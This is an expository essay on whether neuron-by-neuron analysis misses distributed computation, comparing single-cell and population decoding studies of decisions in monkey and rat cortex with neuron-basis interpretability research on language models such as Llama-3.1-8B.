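# Whether neuron-by-neuron analysis misses distributed computation, in cortex and in language models

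## Neurons, tuning curves, populations and bases

Neuron-level analysis is the attempt to explain a neural network one unit at a time, by describing what activates each unit and how its activity affects the rest of the network. Neuroscientists have long worked this way, recording from single cells in an animal's brain. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of artificial networks, do much the same with language models. Explaining a network this way is difficult if its computation is distributed, meaning that it depends on the joint activity of several neurons and can't be explained by any one of them.

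When neuroscientists decoded decisions from many cortical cells at once, they saw events, such as wavering between two options, that each cell's average response had hidden. Interpretability researchers have disagreed in 2026 about whether studying a language model neuron by neuron hides something comparable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons in modern models have one main job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text they process. The question is for which purposes, if any, a neuron-level account of a network is adequate.

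### Spikes, trials and tuning curves

A cortical neuron is a cell in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It receives signals from thousands of other cells, and when they excite it enough, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so researchers mostly count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, so 12 spikes in 0.4 seconds is a rate of 30 spikes per second.

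In each trial of an experiment, the animal sees a stimulus or an offer and responds. Each condition is repeated many times because a cell's spiking varies even when the task stays the same, and averaging over the repeats gives a steadier number. A neuron's tuning curve is this average plotted against one variable, such as the strength of a stimulus or the value of an option. The standard example comes from the primary visual cortex, where single cells have bell-shaped tuning curves for the orientation of a visual stimulus, as *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* recounts. A cell might average 40 spikes per second for a vertical bar, 20 for a tilted one and 5 for a horizontal one.

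Averaging a neuron's firing rate over trials can hide what it did on each one. Suppose a cell fires at 10 spikes per second on half the trials and at 30 on the other half. Its average is 20, a rate at which it never fired. This problem is especially likely in studies of decisions, because the same stimulus can lead to different choices on different trials. *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* explains that, in the simplest models, noise makes the animal's estimate of the evidence differ from one presentation to the next, and averaging over many presentations produces a graded signal that varies with stimulus strength. A smooth average curve is therefore compatible with quite different neural activity on single trials.

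Researchers would like to follow the decision variable, a quantity that tracks how far a choice currently leans towards one option. One neuron is a poor guide to it over short intervals, because a neuron firing at 30 spikes per second produces on average only 1.5 spikes in a twentieth of a second. Single-trial decoding therefore uses the joint activity of many neurons to estimate the variable moment by moment within one trial. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex*, the preprint of the study of choice just mentioned, proposes that each neuron still has a tuning function, for the decision variable itself, so that its firing rate at any instant depends on the variable's value at that instant.

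### Directions, bases and rotations

The joint activity of a group of cells is a point in a space with one axis for each cell. If cell A fires at 20 spikes per second and cell B at 15, the state of the pair is the point (20, 15). A hundred cells need a hundred axes, but the arithmetic is the same. In the orientation example, the visual population's average responses to all orientations lie on a ring in this space, just as orientation itself is circular.

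Now suppose that both cells respond to two things at once: the value *v* of an offer, and the animal's choice *c*, which is +1 for left and −1 for right. Let their rates be

A = 10 + 3*v* + 4*c*

B = 10 + 4*v* − 3*c*

Neuroscientists call this response to combinations of task variables mixed selectivity. For an offer of value 2, a choice of left gives the point (20, 15) and a choice of right gives (12, 21). Neither cell's rate alone determines the value or the choice. But in the sum 0.6A + 0.8B, the choice terms cancel, leaving 14 + 5*v*, which is 24 for both points. In the difference 0.8A − 0.6B, the value terms cancel, leaving 2 + 5*c*, which is 7 for left and −3 for right.

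Each of these weighted combinations of neurons is a direction in the space. A single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. A basis is a full set of axes for describing any point, and in the neuron basis each axis is the activity of one neuron. Using 0.8A − 0.6B and 0.6A + 0.8B as the axes instead rotates the old axes by about 37 degrees. The point (20, 15) becomes (7, 24), which is still 25 from the origin. The rotation loses no information, because it can be reversed, and only changes which quantities are easy to see.

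Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from single cells while macaques made cost-benefit decisions, and found separable directions in the population's activity for value and for choice. Artificial networks also have meaningful directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, added an image model's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum closely approximated its activity for a picture containing both. If concepts combine by addition like this, it is natural to think of each as a direction.

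### The neuron in a language model

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that appears in much of this research, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward or MLP block then works on each position separately. Both add their output to the list, so that the residual stream is a running sum, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

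new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The neurons are the hidden units inside the MLP block, 14,336 of them in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In most recent models they are gated. Training gives each neuron three fixed vectors: a gate vector *g*, an up vector *u* and an output vector *w*. If *x* is the suitably rescaled residual stream that enters the block, the neuron computes

activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

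output = activation × *w*

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The nonlinearity is SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^−*z*), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones nearly to zero. With a gate input of 4 and an up input of 2, the activation is about 3.93 × 2 = 7.9. With a gate input of −4 and the same up input, it is about −0.14. The gate therefore largely determines whether the neuron is active, and the up input determines the size of the activation and, when the gate is open, its sign.

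A neuron can only push the residual stream along one line, because it adds its activation times one fixed vector, a column of the down-projection matrix. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a vector that the context switches on. The sign of the activation determines the direction of the push along that line. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of its vector.

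A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The John neuron would look polysemantic from the texts that activate it, but it does one thing when judged by its output. Polysemanticity is related to mixed selectivity but not the same, since mixed selectivity concerns variables that an experimenter has chosen and varied, whereas polysemanticity depends on a reader's judgment that the activating texts are unrelated.

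Artificial neurons do not spike, and the same text gives the same activation every time, apart from rounding, so there are no noisy repeats to average over. The nearest equivalent is describing a neuron's behaviour on millions of different passages in one line, which can hide variety just as an average over trials can.

### When the axes matter

Although rotation loses no information, whether neurons are the right axes depends on what the network does next. For example, a simple nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the point (1, −2) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes as before, the point becomes (2, −1) and the same rule turns it into (2, 0). Rotating back gives (1.6, −1.2) instead of (1, 0). The results differ because the rule acts on each neuron separately, so applying it along other axes is a different operation.

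A basis is privileged when the network's operations single it out in this way, and there is reason to expect features to line up with its axes. Arora and colleagues argue that MLP activations, measured after the nonlinearity and before the down projection, form a privileged basis, and that the MLP's output does not, because the down projection has mixed the neurons. Some earlier studies used "neurons" to mean coordinates of the output, so comparing results requires checking which activations each study measured.

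In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and leave the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. In practice, however, Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* confirmed that individual coordinates have special significance. The paper tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training, which rescales each coordinate separately.

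Features may not line up with individual neurons even when there is a reason for them to. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which leaves too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Whether features line up with neurons may also differ between parts of one model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the MLP neurons.

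### Three questions

Arguments over neurons often run together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does one neuron alone explain the behaviour?
- Are neurons good coordinates for describing it, even if the description needs several of them?
- Can the computation only be described in directions that cut across many neurons?

A hypothetical network has to choose between "is", "are", "was" and "were". Neuron P has activity 1 when the subject is plural and 0 otherwise, and neuron T has activity 1 when the sentence is in the past tense and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "were" when P + T − 1 is above zero, which happens only if both neurons are active. Neither neuron alone explains "were", since P is just as active before "are" and T before "was". The neurons are still excellent coordinates, because each has a plain meaning and the rule that combines them is short. Rotating the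 axes by 37 degrees turns P + T − 1 into 0.2 times one new coordinate plus 1.4 times the other, minus 1. The rotated rule is equally correct, but each coordinate now mixes number and tense.

Llama-3.1-8B has a distributed behaviour that can still be described by listing six neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons, each in a different layer, together promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers, then removed members of the six and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.06 with all six neurons present, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all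 six removed. With only the strongest neuron kept, it was 0.68, so that neuron produces much of the effect but is not indispensable and not quite sufficient on its own.

The example of value and choice in cells A and B is closer to the case where only directions that cut across neurons will work. With two cells, value is easy to write as 0.6A + 0.8B. If value were a sum over ten thousand neurons, each with a small weight and each mixing in a dozen other things, a list of neurons would be complete but nearly useless. Every direction is a weighted sum of neurons, so any computation can in principle be described in the neuron basis. The dispute is over how long that description gets and whether its parts mean anything, and both are matters of degree.

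The distinction is easy to lose. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who defend neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, write that neurons could have failed if the meaningful units had been "clusters of neurons, or directions and manifolds in activation space" (a manifold is a curved surface such as the ring above). But neurons still work as coordinates when the unit is a cluster of six neurons, unlike when it is a direction spread over thousands.

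Coordinates that work well for explaining one output may also fail to give a single explanation of the whole task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits, small sets of components that cause a behaviour, for 1,000 examples across six tasks. Removing a task's own neuron circuit damaged performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. Yet the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a small fraction of each example's circuit.

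### What can be decoded and what the network uses

A further distinction, between information present in the activity and information the circuit uses, applies to all three questions. Suppose that the only cell downstream of A and B receives 0.6A + 0.8B. A researcher who records both cells can decode the animal's choice perfectly from 0.8A − 0.6B, but the downstream cell receives 24 whether the choice was left or right, so this circuit does not use the information about choice.

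The usual decoding tool for language models is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a variable from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing can yield plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis found brain regions predictive of social emotions in a dead salmon.

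A link with behaviour is better evidence. *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* found that fluctuations in spiking correlated with the upcoming choice in two macaques. But a cell's activity can correlate with a choice that other cells produce, and ruling that out requires an intervention. *Flexible coding schemes in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex underlie decision-making during delay discounting* used light to silence cells in rats, and concluded from the animals' response times that the silencing interfered with deliberation over a reward delayed by eight seconds.

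The counterpart in a language model is ablation, which replaces a unit's activity with zero or with its average to see what changes. The average is often safer, because a zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers measure how much of a behaviour remains when only the selected units are kept (faithfulness) and how much remains when those units are removed (completeness). Lower completeness scores are better, so a perfect selection scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

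Ablation can also mislead. Removing the "an" neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them matters, so Shilov and colleagues removed them in groups. As a control, they removed six randomly chosen neurons, which barely changed most predictions. This control is needed because, according to Méloux and colleagues, causal analyses are among the methods that can produce convincing explanations of random networks.

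## Measuring a cortical decision one cell at a time

Much of what neuroscientists know about decisions comes from recording one cortical cell, often for less than an hour, while a trained monkey makes hundreds of choices, and then starting again with another cell. The analysis usually has seven steps:

1. Choose a variable, such as the strength of a motion signal or the amount of juice on offer, and vary it from trial to trial.
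2. Repeat every condition, often 15 times or more.
3. Align the trials to an event, such as the start of the stimulus or of the animal's response.
4. Count the spikes in a fixed time window and average the counts over trials.
5. Fit a tuning curve to the averages. The simplest is a straight line, rate = *a* + *b* × value.
6. Test whether the fitted effect, here the slope *b*, is larger than chance would produce.
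7. Relate the cell to the animal's choices, by comparing either their sensitivity to the stimulus or their fluctuations on identical trials.

The choice of event in step 3 can change the result. Suppose a cell fires a short burst just before each eye movement, and the animal takes between 400 and 900 milliseconds to respond. The average has a sharp peak if the analyst aligns the trials to the movement, but a low, wide hump if the analyst aligns them to the stimulus, because the same spikes then spread over half a second.

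The test in step 6 has to account for how many times it is run. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports recordings from 786 cells in two monkeys, with each trial divided into nine time windows. It counts the activity of one cell in one window as a separate "neuronal response", which makes 7,074 responses. If none of them carried a signal, about 350 would still pass a 5% threshold, and about seven would pass a 0.1% threshold.

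### Comparing a cell with the animal

*Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision* (Newsome, Britten and Movshon, 1989) first reported, in brief, an experiment that compared how well single cells and the monkey they were recorded from distinguished directions of motion. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) described the experiment in full. The cells were in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where most cells respond more to motion in one direction than in others. The monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds, then looked towards one of two lights to report the direction of motion. Some of the dots moved together while the rest appeared at random places. Trials were harder when the percentage of dots moving together, called the coherence, was lower.

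The experimenters fitted the task to each cell. They placed the patch on the part of the visual field the cell responded to, used the cell's preferred speed, and had the monkey choose between the cell's preferred direction and the opposite one. A block had 15 trials in each direction at each of 6 to 10 coherence levels.

The monkey's psychometric function plots its percentage of correct answers against coherence. A neurometric function is the equivalent curve for a single cell, and plotting it requires a rule for turning spike counts into answers. The rule compares a count from a trial with preferred motion with one from a trial with opposite motion and labels the larger one "preferred." If three preferred trials gave 30, 34 and 38 spikes and three opposite trials gave 26, 31 and 33, the label would be right for seven of the nine possible pairs, or 78%. This percentage is the area under the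 ROC curve, a standard measure of how well two distributions separate. For one MT cell, it was 51% at a coherence of 0.8% and 99% at 12.8%.

Britten and colleagues then fitted both the cell's curve and the monkey's with the function

proportion correct = 1 − 0.5 × exp(−(*c*/α)^β)

where *c* is the coherence and β the steepness. The threshold α is the coherence that gives 82% correct answers. The example cell had a threshold of 4.4%, and the monkey's threshold in the same session was 6.1%.

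Across 216 cells in three monkeys, the ratio of the cell's threshold to the monkey's averaged 1.19. In 109 cases, the cell's performance curve was statistically indistinguishable from the monkey's, and some cells were much more sensitive than the monkey. This is strong evidence that single cells carry enough information for the task. However, the experimenters had set up the task to make each cell as informative as possible, and a cell's threshold correlated only weakly (0.29) with the monkey's threshold in the same session.

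The result is also puzzling because a monkey has many MT cells and ought to do better than any one of them. If their noise were independent, averaging 100 equally good cells would reduce its standard deviation tenfold. Britten and colleagues suggested that the decision uses either a few independent cells or a large pool whose cells share some of their noise. When every pair of cells has a noise correlation of *r*, averaging *N* cells multiplies the variance of the noise by *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*. With *r* = 0.1, averaging 100 cells reduces the standard deviation to about a third, and adding more barely helps. The experimenters recorded one cell at a time, so they could not measure *r* and could not tell which explanation was right.

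### Choice probability

Thresholds compare averages, whereas choice probability measures whether a cell's fluctuations go with the animal's choices. The analyst holds the stimulus constant and sorts the trials by the animal's choice. If one trial is drawn at random from each group, choice probability is the chance that the trial on which the animal chose the cell's preferred direction has more spikes than the other. The arithmetic is the same as before, with choices in place of stimuli. A value of 0.5 means no relationship, and 1 means that the spike count predicts the choice perfectly.

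Britten, Newsome and colleagues, in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, measured choice probability for 299 MT cells in four monkeys. The mean was about 0.55, and cells fired about 7% more on average when the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction. To test each cell, the researchers shuffled the choices among its trials 2,000 times and checked whether the true value fell outside the middle 95% of the shuffled values. Only 25% to 29% of cells passed, depending on the stimulus, but most of those had values above 0.5.

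Several controls supported the idea that the cells contribute to the decision. Showing the same dots on every trial made no detectable difference, so chance variation in the stimulus was not the cause. The relationship disappeared when the experimenters moved the dots outside the part of the visual field the cell responded to. The difference in firing also emerged within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas feedback from a finished decision should have built up gradually.

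A choice probability is still hard to interpret. *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (2015) explains that it reflects both the weight the decision gives to the cell and the noise the cell shares with others, so even a cell with no influence on the choice can have a value well above 0.5. If 10,000 independent, equally weighted cells together fully determined the choice, each would have a choice probability of only about 0.505. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* therefore treats choice probabilities as circumstantial evidence that a cell takes part in the decision.

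The values also vary with the task and the animal. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* reports means of 0.64 and 0.62 for MT cells when monkeys judged which way a cylinder of dots was rotating. For texture judgments, *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* found that choice-related activity in two earlier visual areas was inconsistent between monkeys. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) showed in theory how the relationship between neural responses and choice can change with the strength of the stimulus, so a single number may miss this variation even within one task.

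Britten, Newsome and colleagues found that the cells most sensitive to motion were the most closely tied to the choice, but only in two of their four monkeys. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* found almost no such link when it analysed many MT cells together. A cell's sensitivity to motion correlated at 0.65 with its weight in the combination of cells that best separated the directions, but at only 0.04 with its weight in the combination that best predicted the choice.

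### Ramping cells in the parietal cortex

MT cells respond to the motion itself. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), many cells fire before an eye movement towards a particular place, so researchers put one of the two answer targets there. Roitman and Shadlen (2002) recorded from LIP during a version of the dot task where monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready. The average firing rate climbed while the monkey watched, and it climbed faster when the motion was stronger. It reached roughly the same level just before each movement towards the cell's target.

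Churchland, Kiani and colleagues, in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*, analysed 70 LIP cells with the same pattern. The averages began to depend on the motion about 190 milliseconds after it started, and peaked about 80 milliseconds before the eye movement. Seeing both required aligning the same trials twice, once to the start of the motion and once to the eye movement.

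The usual interpretation is that the cells add up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound, which would make their firing rate a decision variable. But Churchland and colleagues point out that the average could also reflect, for example, a gradual shift of attention, or an abrupt switch from being uncommitted to being committed that happens at a different time on each trial.

### Three classes of orbitofrontal cell

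The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, matters for choices that depend on preference. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* describes the standard task. A monkey sees two sets of coloured squares, where the colour indicates the type of juice and the number of squares indicates the amount. After a delay of one to two seconds, the monkey looks towards the offer it wants. The experimenters infer the relative value of the juices from these choices. If a monkey chooses one drop of juice A as often as two drops of juice B, then a drop of A is worth two drops of B.

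Padoa-Schioppa and Assad introduced this approach in 2006 and found three classes of cell, which Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, review. Take an offer of one drop of A against three of B, with A worth two of B, and suppose that the monkey chooses B:

- Offer value cells track the value of one particular juice, whichever the animal chooses. The value is 2 for an "offer value A" cell and 3 for an "offer value B" cell.
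- Chosen value cells track the value of whatever the animal chooses, which here is 3.
- Chosen juice cells indicate which juice the animal chooses, regardless of the amount.

These variables explained the activity better than many alternatives, including the total value and the difference in value. The responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found the same three classes, but in mice the values were tied to sides rather than juices.

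The classes depend partly on what the experimenters vary. When the group that ran the 786-cell study also varied the cost of the action, some cells encoded the value of the high-cost or low-cost option instead of the value of a particular juice. An experiment without costs could not have revealed this. A cell's tuning curve also changes with context. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing rate of an offer value cell is a linear function of value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range of values on offer. A cell that adds 4 spikes per second per drop when offers go up to five drops would add only 2 when they go up to ten.

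In *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions*, Padoa-Schioppa (2013) found that when two offers were nearly equal in value, chance fluctuations in offer value cells did not tip the choice. They should have if the classes formed a circuit in which offer value cells provide the input and the other two carry the result. Choices in these near-ties instead correlated with the activity of chosen juice cells before the offers appeared. After the offer, those cells reflected how difficult the decision was, but their activity did not look like a race to a threshold.

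This does not rule out offer value cells as the input, since each cell in a large pool can have a tiny choice probability. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* notes that other experiments have causally linked these cells to choice. But the result makes it less certain that the labels describe the mechanism. Hunt, in *What are the neural origins of choice variability?*, suggests that the findings may fit a network in which options compete until one wins. Some decision variables would then emerge from the activity of the whole network, and a cell could correlate with chosen value even if its function is not to represent it.

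### What averaging removes

All these results rest largely on averages over trials, and two simple examples show what such averages can hide.

Suppose a cell fires at 10 spikes per second and then jumps to 30 at a random time on each trial, with every time between 200 and 700 milliseconds equally likely. The average rate across trials is 10 + 20 × (the fraction of trials on which the jump has happened). It is 15 at 325 milliseconds, when a quarter of the trials have jumped, 20 at 450 and 25 at 575. The average is a straight ramp, although the cell never fired at any rate between 10 and 30. If stronger motion made the jumps come earlier, spread evenly between 200 and 450 milliseconds, the ramp would be twice as steep. So a steeper average ramp for stronger motion does not show that the cell ramps on single trials.

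In the second example, a cell fires at 30 spikes per second while the animal is considering option A and at 10 while it is considering option B. The animal switches between the options at different times on each trial. If half the trials are in each state at any moment, the average rate across trials stays at 20 spikes per second (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10), and an analyst would probably conclude that the cell has nothing to do with the decision.

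Sorting the trials by the final choice only partly helps. If the animal spends 60% of the time considering the option it will choose, the average is 22 spikes per second before choices of A and 18 before choices of B. The analyst would then report a weak, steady preference for A, when the cell's firing rate was swinging by 20 spikes per second. Aligning the trials to each change of mind would solve the problem, but the experimenter can't see when those changes happen.

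The second example is a particular problem for a labelled-line code, in which each value cell always stands for the same option. *A neuronal theory of sequential economic choice* criticises this assumption, partly because it requires unnecessary duplication. If what a cell stands for changes with the option under consideration, a tuning curve for the value of one option mixes two different relationships.

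### Looking for hidden states in one cell's spikes

Variance can reveal some of what the average hides. The variance of a spike count has two parts. One comes from the irregularity of spiking, which would be there even if the underlying rate were the same on every trial. The other comes from differences in the rate itself:

total variance = variance of the expected count + average variance from spiking

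In a 100-millisecond window halfway through the first example, the expected spike count is 1 on half the trials and 3 on the other half, so it has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. If the spiking is Poisson, meaning that spikes occur independently at the given rate, it adds a variance equal to the mean, which is 2, for a total of 3. A cell whose firing rate climbed the same way on every trial would have an expected count of 2 each time and a total variance of 2.

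The part that comes from changes in rate also develops differently over time:

| What the cell does on single trials | Average rate | Variance of the expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs identically every time | Ramp | Zero |
| Jumps at a random time | Ramp | Rises, then falls |
| Adds up random steps as it climbs | Ramp | Grows steadily |
| Alternates between two rates | Flat | Constant |
| Keeps one rate per trial, high or low | Flat | Constant |

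The last two rows look the same, but correlations within a trial distinguish them. If the cell keeps one rate, a high count early in the trial predicts a high count later, whereas if it alternates, this relationship weakens as the gap between the windows grows.

Estimating variance takes many trials. With Poisson spiking and a true variance of 2, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.8 for 15 trials and 0.3 for 90. The difference between a variance of 2 and a variance of 3 would therefore be easy to miss in a single block of the MT experiment.

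Churchland and colleagues applied this method to LIP. The variance of the expected count grew steadily as the decision formed, and counts in neighbouring windows were more strongly correlated than counts further apart, as expected if the cells were adding up random steps. A mixture of low and high states would have produced more variance than they observed, so they rejected sudden jumps as an explanation. Researchers still disagree about whether LIP cells step or ramp.

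Two features of the analysis limit what it can show about any one cell. First, nobody can directly observe the variance from spiking, so the researchers assumed it was a fixed multiple of each cell's mean count and estimated the multiple from the moment when the cell was least variable. They acknowledged that this estimate was doubtful, but found that their main conclusions did not depend on its exact value. Second, they had to combine the deviations from all 70 cells to get enough data, so a minority of cells that behaved differently could have gone unnoticed.

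Another approach is to fit models to the spike trains themselves. The analyst compares a model in which the firing rate jumps at an unknown time with one in which it drifts, to see which makes the recorded spikes more probable. A single trial provides little evidence. If a cell jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second halfway through a 500-millisecond period, it fires on average 2.5 spikes in the first half and 7.5 in the second. If it climbs steadily between the same rates, it averages 3.75 and 6.25. The difference is 1.25 spikes in each half, while chance typically shifts each count by about two. Over hundreds of trials the comparison can favour one model, but it depends on both models describing the cell reasonably well.

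With enough trials, one cell's spikes can show that its rate varied in ways the average hid, but they rarely show what happened on a particular trial. In the alternating example, an observer who knew both rates could use the spike count in a 100-millisecond window to guess whether the animal was considering A or B, but would be wrong about 23% of the time. With 20 such cells recorded together, all switching at the same moments but otherwise spiking independently, the observer would be wrong less than once in 500 windows.

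## Decoding a decision moment by moment from many cells

When researchers record many cells at once, they can average over cells instead of over trials. A plain average works well only if the cells respond alike, and they rarely do. Some fire more when the animal favours option A, others fire more when it favours option B, and many fire at nearly the same rate for both. Single-trial decoding therefore gives each cell its own weight.

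The cells have to come from one session, because only cells recorded together went through the same trials. The researcher picks trials with a known answer, for instance because only one option was available, and uses them to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. The next step is to apply the classifier to other trials, one short window after another. With a linear classifier and two options, the output in each window is

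DV = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

where DV stands for decision variable, *z* is a cell's spike count in that window, measured in standard deviations from its mean, *w* is the cell's weight, and *b* is a constant. In logistic regression, a common type of classifier, the DV is the natural logarithm of the odds, so that

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^−DV)

Suppose three cells have weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, and *b* is zero. If their counts are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, the DV is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6, which makes A 93% likely. If the DV is −1 a moment later, A is only 27% likely, and the animal may have changed its mind. The weights define a direction in the population's activity, and the DV is the population's position along it.

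### Training trials, windows and classifiers

Choosing trials to train a decoder is difficult when the state to be decoded is hidden. As *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Neural Ensembles* (Wallis, 2018) points out, an experimenter can label a trial with the picture an animal saw, but not with the option it was considering.

One solution is to train the classifier on forced choices, where the animal has only one option. The labels are then nearly certain, but the method assumes that the cells represent an option the same way when the animal has an alternative. Another solution is to label free choices with the animal's final answer. This trains the classifier on the kind of choice being studied, but it mislabels every window in which the animal was leaning toward the other option.

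Studies of the rat hippocampus, where many cells fire only when the animal is in a particular place, use the rat's actual position as the label. Wallis recounts that at a fork in a maze, the decoded position sweeps down one arm and then the other before the rat chooses. The sweeps disappear as the rat gets used to the task. Heavy training makes averages precise, but it may therefore also remove the deliberation researchers want to study.

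Shorter windows produce more errors. For the 20 alternating cells in the earlier example, the error rate is below 0.2% with 100-millisecond windows, about 1% with 50-millisecond windows, and about 7% with 20-millisecond windows. But longer windows help only while the animal's state stays the same. If the state changes every 150 milliseconds, every 200-millisecond window mixes activity from both states.

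Most of these studies use linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier could detect combinations of cells that a weighted sum misses, but it needs more trials, and more of the separation between options may come from the classifier instead of the brain. The researcher also has to decide whether to use the same weights throughout the trial. Fitting new weights for each time window can track a neural code that changes over time, but then a reversal in the output might come from the new weights instead of a change in neural activity. Fixed weights rule this out but miss information that moves to a different direction in population activity.

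### Noise that looks like wavering

The main danger is that a decoder's errors look just like changes of mind. Suppose an animal never wavers and the decoder is right in 95% of windows. If the errors are independent and each trial has ten windows, a researcher who counted every reversal would conclude that the animal wavered on about 40% of trials (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Counting only large swings in the decoder's output lowers this number, but not to zero.

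The simplest baseline comes from shuffling the labels of the training trials and retraining the classifier, which shows how accurate it would be by chance. But a decoder can be far more accurate than chance and still produce false reversals. A more relevant shuffle exchanges each cell's activity separately among trials with the same offers and the same choice. This keeps every cell's average and variability but breaks up events that the cells shared. If confident reversals are no more common in the real trials than in the shuffled ones, independent noise is enough to explain them.

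Passing this test shows that the cells reversed together, but something unrelated to the decision, such as a change in alertness, could have caused the reversal. Researchers therefore also check whether the decoded reversals predict behaviour, such as errors or slow responses.

They can also decode two groups of cells separately and check whether the outputs waver at the same time, which independent noise would not cause. *Decision state*, an abstract on the seminar-listing site World Wide, describes an experiment in which researchers recorded thousands of neurons across up to 20 brain regions in rats and decoded the decision from each region separately. The outputs fluctuated together to a surprising degree, and a single variable accounted for most of the shared fluctuation.

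### Alternating values in orbitofrontal cortex

Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, taught two monkeys that each picture in a set predicted a particular type and size of reward. According to Wallis in the later review, they usually recorded only 10 to 20 orbitofrontal cells at a time. They trained a classifier to identify a picture's value from the activity it evoked, then applied the classifier to the activity recorded while the monkey chose between two pictures.

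The classifier's output was noisy, but for clear periods it assigned a probability close to 1 to one of the two values. Within a single choice, it often switched from one option's value to the other's and back. The average response of a cell that took part in this switching would mix the two values, like that of the alternating cell in the earlier example.

The evidence that the switches weren't just decoder noise came mainly from behaviour. There were more switches on trials where the monkey chose the less valuable picture. The monkey responded faster when the chosen option's value was more strongly represented relative to the other's. Periods representing the chosen option were also longer and more frequent. These links are hard to explain if the switches were only decoder errors, but with so few cells, some of them probably were noise.

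*Value dynamics affect choice preparation during decision-making* (Balewski, Elston and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with larger recordings, using up to eight probes per session. Two monkeys chose between pictures by moving a lever, and took the more valuable option on 92% and 91% of free choices. The researchers sorted the 16 pictures into four levels of value and trained the decoder to distinguish the levels instead of individual pictures, so that it had enough training trials of each kind. They found the same alternation, and also found it in the anterior cingulate cortex, which has stronger connections to the motor areas. The value signals in the two regions were correlated.

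They also left one cell out of the decoder at a time and compared its firing with the decoded state. The omitted cells were significantly more likely to encode the value that the rest of the population was representing than the value of the alternative. This is direct evidence against independent noise and suggests that most value cells switch from one option to the other together.

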